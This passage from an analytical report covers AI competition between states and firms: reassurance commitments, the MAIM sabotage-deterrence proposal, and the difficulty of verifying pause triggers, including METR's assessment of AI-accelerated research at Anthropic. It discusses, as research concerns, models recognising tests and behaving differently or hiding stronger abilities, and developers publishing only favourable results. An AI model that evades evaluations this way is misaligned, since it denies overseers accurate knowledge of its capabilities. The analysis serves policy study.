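In Fearon's model, a sunk cost separates serious leaders from bluffers because bluffers do not find it worth incurring. Sunk costs do not separate restrained governments from aggressive ones here, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding a war. It will accept any sunk or installment cost that a restrained government would, wait until it has the advantage, and then use it. Tying hands can still work, but the penalty for breaking the promise has to be at least as large as everything an aggressive government would gain from dominance. The same holds for reducible costs.

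#### The power shift and the type shift

Patell and Guest call the first difficulty the power shift problem. A penalty that would deter the United States today might not deter it once it had a decisive advantage. A sum of money that now seems enormous could be trivial to an economy transformed by AI, and other states might no longer have any way to punish it. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that, by definition, nobody could stop a state with such an advantage from reneging on its earlier treaties. Its author thinks a country that alone developed superintelligent AI would be more likely than not to gain that advantage. Patell and Guest are much less sure that this is technically possible, partly because the country would also have to protect itself from nuclear retaliation.

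American voters might not punish a broken promise of restraint either. Most research on audience costs concerns threats rather than promises not to act. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that a public that values consistency should also punish leaders who promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible, but they doubt that voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

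The type shift problem is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. Voters can replace it, or its members may change their minds as dominance comes within reach. Let c be the rival's loss from a war, V its larger loss from being trampled, and p the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive. The rival expects to lose pV by waiting and c by fighting, so it waits only if p is no more than c/V. If it would lose 20 from a war and 100 from being trampled, it will wait only if the chance is 20 percent or less.

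#### Removing the option

A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems by making trampling impossible or extremely difficult. The United States could guarantee that its AI systems lack the abilities needed for trampling, such as designing decisive new weapons, or that they would refuse to use those abilities even if their operators asked.

Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse such requests reliably. Rivals would also need proof that the known systems had these limits and that no other systems were hidden in secret data centres. Even a system with the right limits might contribute to ordinary research that others could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the limits. Patell and Guest consider requiring each generation of AI to pass its limits on to the next, but this would make the systems harder to correct if something went wrong, and someone could use the same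 method to entrench bad principles.

They also describe weaker measures that the United States could begin sooner:

- Developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Government rules could require audits and a public process before anyone removed it.
- Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint to the relevant military and political posts.
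- The Pentagon could stop using an exemption that limits what Congress learns about its most secret weapons programmes, at least for weapons derived from AI.
- Congress could require consultation before any first strike and tighten the rules on reporting covert action. Under the present rules, a president can keep most members of the intelligence committees uninformed indefinitely.

The wording of such laws would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Similar wording might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Some of the measures could also alarm rivals by suggesting that the United States expected to have new weapons soon.

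#### Chips abroad and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest consider their strongest proposals speculative and, at present, very unlikely to win American support. In one, the United States would keep many AI chips in a country it had little control over. It could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This is a reducible cost, and it has an advantage over a deposit of money because the United States could wait to get a deposit back before attacking. An aggressive American government might still try to capture the chips, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked its rival.

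Another proposal is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up a meaningful share of the arsenal, and neither side must be able to fool them about whether an attack had happened. A limit on where a weapon can operate would be easier to check than a ban on striking first. A third proposal would automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, after a first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a somewhat similar mechanism, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violation unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A harsher automatic penalty would do more damage if a false alarm triggered it.

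#### How a rival's uncertainty helps

Patell and Guest think that if rivals were certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to trample them, reassuring them would take major policy effort and technical breakthroughs, and might still fail. Real governments are less certain, so they need less reassurance. In the example above, the rival will wait if it puts the chance of being trampled at 20 percent or less. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then use it to trample the rival. The overall chance is 15 percent, so the rival waits. If the rival became certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the United States would have to reduce the 60 percent chance to 20 percent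 to keep the rival waiting.

Modest measures may therefore be enough while those doubts last, and rivals who expect to catch up would need reassurance only for a limited time. But rapid progress in AI could remove the doubts before the United States could build stronger measures. This is a reason to start early on the ones that take longest, such as methods for checking what an AI system can do.

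### What a company can bind itself with

Courts can enforce a company's promises if someone has the right and a reason to sue, so legal structure is a possible commitment device. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI put its business into one in 2025. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others and a stated public benefit. The law does not require them to pause a dangerous project, and only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how they balance these interests. Public benefit status helps directors justify keeping an expensive pledge, but they face little risk of punishment under it for breaking one.

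A trust with power over the board can make a promise harder to break, because it changes who makes the decision. Anthropic announced in 2023 that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, would eventually elect a majority of the board. But the company also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Formal power may also fail if staff turn against the people who use it. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

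A contract with an outsider can impose a definite penalty, but the outsider has to want to enforce it. An investor or customer who would profit from the new model may prefer to waive the penalty, just as the third party in Schelling's example might cancel the buyer's bet. A charity that stood to receive the money would have more reason to insist on payment. American and English courts may also refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than the other party's loss, and the penalty may need to be that large to exceed the profit from breaking the promise.

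Laws that hold companies to their published policies can impose an outside penalty for breaking a promise, and evaluators working inside a company can make a breach harder to hide. A developer that relies on its own stake faces a smaller version of the power shift problem. A deposit of $1 billion might hold it to a pledge this year but not after its revenue has grown tenfold. A stake in the company's own shares would work better over time because its value would tend to rise with the temptation to break the promise.

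## Can threats to sabotage a rival's AI project be believed?

A state that fears what a rival might do with advanced AI can threaten to damage the rival's project before it is finished, instead of relying on the rival's promises. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a national security plan built around such threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other with nuclear weapons and survive.

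### The proposal

MAIM concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might gain a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps even over rivals with nuclear weapons. If that state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would fear for their survival in both cases, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project before either happens. A state that foresees this has less reason to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues both predict that states will behave this way and recommend that they make the arrangement more stable.

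A red line is an action that a state says it will answer with a penalty or an attack. The main red line in MAIM is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Hendrycks's example is thousands of AIs doing this research. A lead of a few months might not matter much today, but it could become decisive if the leader's AI began improving itself rapidly.

The response would follow an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with covert sabotage gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether it needs to go further.

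To keep the plan working, states should also tell each other which projects they would consider dangerous, and learn to distinguish those from ordinary commercial services. They should build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting the centres so heavily that a rival could no longer disrupt them. Eventually, inspections could replace some of the spying.

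### Attacking first instead of striking back

Under MAD, a state attacks only in retaliation, which protects both sides if enough weapons survive a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when striking first makes sense. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, V the value of succeeding, and D the loss if the enemy can strike back. Leaving aside the cost of mounting the strike, attacking makes sense only if πV is larger than (1 − π)D. With a 10 percent chance of success, V would have to be more than nine times D, and this multiple grows without limit as π approaches zero.

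In the same model, a race to build AI that matches human abilities offers no such protection, because the loser has nothing left to retaliate with. A rival can act only before the leader finishes. This assumes that the winner could neutralise every nuclear weapon. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the MAIM debate, Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could do this. States can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and dozens of warheads might survive an attack.

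Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, had earlier listed features of MAD that MAIM lacks or may lack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, the other side can see it coming and trace it to its source, and retaliation is very likely to succeed, whereas AI progress is gradual and partly hidden, and sabotage might fail. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that this comparison judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation, although MAIM depends on preemption, like American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They added that MAIM has to last only some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

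The reply explains why MAIM does not need a weapon that survives a first strike, but not why a threat of preemption would be believable. A state that retaliates has already been attacked, whereas a state that preempts must start hostilities based on a forecast, against a rival that may have nuclear weapons.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling dealt with a similar problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to capsize it and drown them both unless the other rows, his companion will not believe him. He will be more persuasive if he starts rocking the boat, because it might then tip over even if he doesn't want it to. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. In the same way, a state that would never choose a nuclear war might still take a step that creates some risk of one.

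Suppose a challenger would gain 20 from an AI project if nobody opposed it, and would lose 100 in a disaster such as a war that neither side wants. If the risk of disaster is r, the challenger's expected gain from going ahead is 20(1 − r) − 100r, which is negative when r is above 20/120, or about 17 percent. The defender gains 30 if the challenger gives way and also loses 100 in a disaster, so it will run a risk of up to 30/130, or about 23 percent.

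At a risk of 20 percent, the challenger expects to lose 4 by going ahead. The defender expects to gain 4 by creating the risk, provided the challenger gives way if there is no disaster. The threat therefore works. A threat of certain disaster would fail because the challenger knows the defender would lose 100 by carrying it out.

A larger prize changes the result. If the project is worth 200 to the challenger, the risk must be above 200/300, or 67 percent, and a defender with only 30 at stake will not run it. But a defender that fears for its survival has more at stake too:

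| Challenger's prize | Defender's stake | Risk needed to deter | Most the defender will risk | Can the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 17% | 23% | Yes |
| 200 | 30 | 67% | 23% | No |
| 200 | 300 | 67% | 75% | Yes, at great risk |

If both sides would lose the same amount in a disaster, the threat can work only when the defender's stake is larger than the challenger's prize. Under MAIM's premise, both are very large. In the last row, the defender must create at least a two-in-three chance of disaster. If the challenger misjudged the defender even once, the disaster would probably happen.

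The defender could instead make stopping more attractive by offering to limit its own AI development. Delaney notes that the United States could achieve most of its objectives in a world where it and China both survive as major powers. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 150 to the challenger and winning is worth 200. The challenger goes ahead only if 200(1 − r) − 100r is more than 150, so the risk needed to deter it falls back to 17 percent, and the defender can manage with a much less dangerous threat.

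### Seven conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis set out a checklist for deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives his own views. A state's threat has to meet seven conditions:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state can monitor the line.
3. The state can communicate the line clearly.
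4. The rival believes that the state is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes that the state is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the rival's likely gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thought MAIM's biggest problem was the lack of a clear red line that states could monitor, and he also doubted that sabotage could do enough damage to deter a determined state. He saw arguments both ways on the seventh condition. Leaders who dislike risk might give up a project that sabotage would probably ruin, but leaders who fear losing the race might accept risks they would normally refuse.

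### Can anyone see the red line?

Abecassis argues that drawing the line at fully automated AI research may leave too little time to respond, because a rival would already have deployed systems that can do it. An earlier line is difficult to define, because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model that a company builds for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. A foreign government would have to judge those abilities from a distance.

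Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. If that time proves too short, they say, inspections would let states enforce limits at an earlier stage. Abecassis considers this circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with spying and add inspections later. That approach works only for projects that spies can find and understand.

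Jason Ross Arnold identified four obstacles to observing a rival's progress in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

- Chips, computing power and data centres are incomplete guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost much less than American ones.
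- A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies could recognise it.
- Many laboratories at many sites might contribute to the work.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, especially since a spy who learns how far a rival has come might also steal what it has built.

Misjudging a rival's project could be dangerous whether a government attacks or holds back. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence, and sabotages the project. China then retaliates. If the United States instead missed a real breakthrough, it might never get another chance to respond. Each government also knows that the other faces this choice, so each has a reason to attack first.

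In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised the same concern, warning that the two sides could end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but a government with sabotage plans ready and a public threat to honour is more likely to act on a false alarm than one with neither. The clearer communication that MAIM recommends would have to outweigh that effect.

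### Can sabotage stop a project, or only slow it?

Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that its action will probably fail. Deterrence by punishment persuades it that even success would leave it worse off, because of sanctions or attacks on something else it values. Most steps on MAIM's escalation ladder are denial, and the wider hostilities at the top are punishment. Strategists often consider denial more stable, provided it is believable.

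Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects without defeating them, because developers can usually restore earlier work and their computing power is spread across several sites and operators. In the war games he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He acknowledges that the sample is small. Rehman and colleagues add that a state forced by sabotage to abandon its programme loses little more than one that stops voluntarily, so a threatened state may decide to continue and risk being sabotaged.

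Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the project costs 20 to run and success is worth 200. If sabotage carries no risk of war, the challenger goes ahead unless the sabotage works more than 90 percent of the time. If going ahead also brings a 20 percent risk of war, with a loss of 100, sabotage has to work more than 75 percent of the time to deter the challenger. With the risk of war, less reliable sabotage can be enough, but the threat is then partly one of punishment.

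Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage could do more than this. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is poor, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. A developer could protect itself better, but this would take time and money away from its research. They argue that the threat is useful even if the rival carries on, because the rival may choose less dangerous methods, or may reveal its intentions by hardening its facilities and refusing to negotiate.

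Delay may matter more than Abecassis allows. As Delaney points out, the danger to China depends on the gap between its AI and America's. If China is six months behind, a six-month delay to the American project could close the gap. A state much further behind would gain less. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

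MAIM also depends on projects remaining easy to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney concludes that a government that favours MAIM should not give its developers the strongest possible cybersecurity. But weak security would also help terrorists steal AI models, and keeping AI from terrorists is another main aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

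### Would a state dare to carry out the threat?

A state that threatens sabotage can face a counter-threat. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which they interpret to mean that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination than to risk nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation, although that would also be risky.

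Governments also treat training an AI model as a normal commercial activity, while a missile attack on a data centre would be an act of war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. Policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take such a risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

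According to Hendrycks and Khoja, attitudes will change as national security officials come to understand the danger. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Intelligence agencies and military cyber commands already spy on their rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they could start targeting AI projects without a new doctrine. This is a good reason to believe threats of spying and cyber sabotage, but a weaker reason to expect missile strikes, which a political leader would have to order. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls the RAND team's objection that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

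States can therefore make believable threats of covert sabotage and cyberattack, but these would probably only delay a project. Threats of the attacks most likely to stop a project are much harder to believe. MAIM seems best suited to a close race in which a delay would be enough.

Delaney estimated how likely MAIM is to predict events correctly, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thought there was about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he gave a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 percent. If each estimate were 10 points higher, the result would be 39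 percent, and if each were 10 points lower, it would be 15 percent. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but neither government could safely ignore a chance of that size or rely on it.

### When ambiguity strengthens a threat

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. In Delaney's example, NATO countries have not specified exactly what would cause them to shoot down Russian aircraft that enter their airspace, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would. Neither case proves that ambiguity deterred anyone, because Russia and other rivals may have had other reasons for holding back.

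A state still has good reasons to leave a line vague. A rival that knows exactly where the line is can safely go right up to it. A vague line also lets the state wait for better information before committing itself publicly to a precise one.

The usual objection is that the challenger will use "salami slicing", advancing in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. Whether this works depends on how the risk is spread across the steps. If the challenger divides its original project, worth 20, into ten steps worth 2 each, a disaster risk of about 2 percent per step is enough to make each one a bad bet. If a vague threat puts that much risk on every step, slicing gains the challenger nothing.

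Suppose, though, that hardly anyone would start a crisis over a single step, so each step carries only a 0.5 percent risk. The challenger then takes all ten steps, at a total risk of about 5 percent, far less than the 17 percent needed to deter the project as a whole.

Ambiguity is therefore most useful against an act that is large, visible and hard to reverse. The United States deliberately leaves open how it would respond to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but an invasion would be obvious when it came. The automation of AI research, by contrast, has been gradual. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the world was arguably already in the early stages of AI improving itself, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering. This happened through ordinary commercial work, and it would be hard to name a day on which a rival should have objected, so a vague red line invites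 developers to test how far they can go.

The escalation ladder may help, since a defender can answer a small step with a small penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if other communication fails, a defender can use early acts of sabotage to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. They also say that sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it, because a developer that expects its project to fail has less reason to start. They are right about deterrence by denial, and secrecy even makes the threat more believable, because an attacker who can hide has less retaliation to fear.

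But secrecy makes sabotage a weaker signal. A developer that suffers an unexplained failure may blame an accident or the wrong country, and it will not know what it must do to prevent another. A defender that wants its rival to stop at a particular point must tell the rival, at least privately, who acted and why, which increases the risk of retaliation. The defender could name a few activities that will always bring a response, without specifying how severe it will be. The rival could then not assume that a small step would go unanswered, and the defender would not be committed to war.

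### Deterrence policy in 2026

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the organisation Hendrycks directs, has urged policymakers to put *Superintelligence Strategy* into action, but the American government does not seem to have done so. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and other fields. The group ranked a national AI deterrence strategy as the top priority in AI security, which suggests that the United States still lacked one in July 2026.

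They want the United States to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. This is close to the opposite of MAIM, under which each side would leave its projects open to disruption. If the United States succeeded, China's threats of sabotage would become less believable.

Two RAND proposals from 2026 would also make sabotage less effective. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so he would also have the United States disperse and protect its AI facilities, keep up with its rivals and prepare society to withstand AI-enabled attacks. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment when one country could seize control. If he is wrong, each country would be most tempted to break its promise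 when the other was about to pull ahead.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience, and they want to keep as many long-term options as possible open for American leaders. Resilience has option value because it is useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, and it works even if no rival believes a threat. It does much less about the other danger that MAIM addresses, because protecting data centres at home does not stop a rival from building a superintelligence and losing control of it.

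## What happens when nobody can prove that a trigger has been reached?

Threats of sabotage are hard to rely on partly because one state can rarely see whether another has crossed a red line. A frontier developer that has pledged to pause can examine its own model, but it may be unable or unwilling to prove to anyone else whether the trigger has been reached. Economists have studied this problem in contracts since the 1980s.

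### What the parties see and what a judge can check

Suppose a firm hires a caterer to serve its staff good food. The firm and the caterer can both taste that the soup is bad, but a judge who hears the case months later can't. The soup's quality is observable, because both parties can tell how good it is, but not verifiable, because they can't prove it to the judge. A contract can make payment depend on how many meals arrive, but a clause about taste would be hard to enforce.

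Oliver Hart and John Moore built a model of this kind in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). A buyer and a seller both learn what a good is worth and what it costs to make. A court can see only whether the good changed hands and what the buyer paid, so the contract can depend only on those two facts. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not cover what to do in every situation. Most real contracts are incomplete, if only because nobody can foresee everything.

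Somebody has to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that this residual control right belongs to whoever owns the asset in question, and that it affects how hard people work beforehand. In one of their examples, an insurance agent who owns his list of clients can take it to another insurer, so he has good reason to look for clients who will stay. He has less reason to look for them if the insurer owns the list.

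People who test AI models can face the same difficulty. Suppose an evaluator could spend 6 to build a test whose results would be worth 10 to regulators, but only if the test runs on a developer's newest model. If the developer controls access, it can wait until the test exists and then demand half of the 10. The evaluator foresees that it will receive only 5, so it doesn't build the test. It would build the test if it had a guaranteed right of access.

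When a result plainly meets the trigger in a pledge to pause, outsiders can object if the developer carries on. If it is unclear whether the trigger has been met, the developer decides whether to pause, because it owns the model and controls the computers that run it. Strict wording does little to change this if outsiders cannot check whether the trigger has been met.

### Can a clever contract replace proof?

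In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that the parties to a contract can often do as well as they would with a judge who could see everything, if they know the facts themselves and can say in advance what each possible outcome would be worth to them. The contract can then give them reasons to report the facts truthfully.

Here is how such a contract might work for a pause. Suppose, as before, that carrying on is worth 8 more to the developer than pausing. The developer and an outside evaluator both know whether the model is dangerous, but a judge does not. Over the next year, claims for damage would cost the developer 10 on average if the model is dangerous (the 8 already allows for this) and 1 if it is safe. The contract has four steps:

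1. The developer declares the model safe or dangerous. If it says "dangerous", it pauses.
2. If it says "safe", the evaluator can accept this or challenge it.
3. A challenge costs the developer a fine of 20 at once. The developer may then buy insurance against the damage claims for 5.
4. If the developer buys the insurance, the evaluator receives the 20. If the developer declines, the evaluator pays a fine of 20 too.

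A developer with a dangerous model would buy the insurance, since it saves 10 in claims for a price of 5. The evaluator knows this and will challenge any false claim of safety, so lying would leave the developer with 8 − 20 − 5 + 10 = −7. Pausing leaves it with 0, so it admits the danger. A developer with a safe model would decline the insurance, and the evaluator won't challenge it because the evaluator would then have to pay the fine. The judge only has to check whether the developer bought the insurance, and never has to examine the model. The developer has to pay its fine whether or not it buys the insurance, because otherwise it would decline the insurance to avoid the fine.

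Contracts like this are rare, and economists have found several reasons. Hart and Moore pointed out that the parties can later agree to cancel the contract, so they may not expect to face the fines. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012 that even slight doubts about what the other party knows can stop such a scheme from getting the parties to tell the truth. When Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening tried schemes with large fines in laboratory experiments, people often retaliated against those who had challenged them fairly. An evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill next year would have reason to fear the same retaliation.

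A more basic obstacle with AI is that the developer and the evaluator may both be unsure what the model can do. No scheme for making people report the facts will help if they do not know them.

### Why "the model can do X" is hard to settle

Many triggers are vague. Karnofsky's proposed tripwire for weapons advice depends on a "substantial" chance that a malicious actor would succeed, and honest experts could disagree about whether 8 percent qualifies.

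Even with a precise trigger, a test measures only what a model does with the tools, instructions and computing power that the testers give it. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the techniques they studied for improving a finished model, such as letting it use tools, raised its performance at least as much as training it with five times the computing power would. A model that falls short of a trigger in March might therefore reach it in June with no further training. Developers can also run a model with far more computing power than outside testers can, so they might find abilities that the testers miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose figure of 10,000 times as much.

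A model can distort a test's result by recognising the test and behaving differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic's models had by then done so well on its research tests that it could learn little from high scores. According to the review, Anthropic based its finding about their abilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. It judged that the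 report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI might greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

The developer runs many of the tests itself, and a positive finding means delaying its product or losing its lead. Karnofsky has argued that triggers with such consequences distort the assessment of risk. Even without lying, the developer can ask for one more test or interpret an ambiguous result in its own favour.

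### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 10 percent of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of those but also raises a false alarm on 20 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test raises an alarm on 90 of the 100 dangerous models and 180 of the 900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 270 alarms, or one in three, are real.

A developer that wants to carry on can then truthfully say that the alarm is probably false, but carrying on may still be the wrong choice. Suppose that pausing means a loss of 8, that a dangerous model would do harm of 100, and that one alarm in three is real. Carrying on after an alarm would do harm of about 33 on average, so the developer should pause. At the same odds, it should pause whenever a dangerous model would do harm of more than 24. But if the developer bears only a fifth of the harm, its own average loss from carrying on is less than 7, and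 it will not want to pause.

Demanding stronger proof can increase the total loss. A stricter test might raise a false alarm on only 5 percent of safe models but catch only 60 percent of dangerous ones. Most of its alarms would be real, and so easier to defend before a judge. But for every 1,000 models, it would miss 40 dangerous ones instead of 10, and at the same costs the total loss would rise from 3,160 to 4,840.

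A second test helps considerably if its errors are independent of the first test's. If it is as accurate as the first, a model that sets off both alarms has a 69 percent chance of being dangerous, and one that sets off only the first has a 6 percent chance. The second test adds much less information if the model can recognise both tests.

A clean result is also weaker evidence of safety when models recognise tests. In the original example, only 1.4 percent of the models that pass are dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that would have set off the alarm recognise the test and behave well, the figure rises to 7 percent.

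A developer could also run three independent versions of the test and publish only the best result. This would raise a dangerous model's chance of appearing to pass from 10 percent to 27 percent.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

In 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its trigger for AI that speeds up the development of better AI had been reached. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, summarises the version in force since July. By her account, the trigger is reached if Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall abilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power or other resources.

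In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) noted that the company was already using its models heavily for research and engineering, and that they wrote a large majority of its production code. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reported that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report than in the public one. The private version's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly be above two.

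METR saw the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

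#### How fast was progress?

METR also investigated for itself and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that they took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

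Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR's estimates varied with how it used the index:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Index of Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
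| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The lower figure in the last row has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current increase, but was much less sure of this. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

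#### Did that meet the threshold?

Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading, but the policy's wording allows others. It does not make clear whether AI must account for the whole doubling in the pace of progress. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then AI alone would have made it only 1.8 times as fast. METR's comparison period may also differ from the policy's. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

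It also matters which speed a trigger measures. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra explains how this could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Progress comes from computing power for training as well as better software, so software research might have to run two to three times as fast to double the total. That research in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in research, or about four to nine times. She raises this to around ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. A trigger that mentioned only "research twice as fast" would therefore fire at very different times depending on which of these speeds it referred to.

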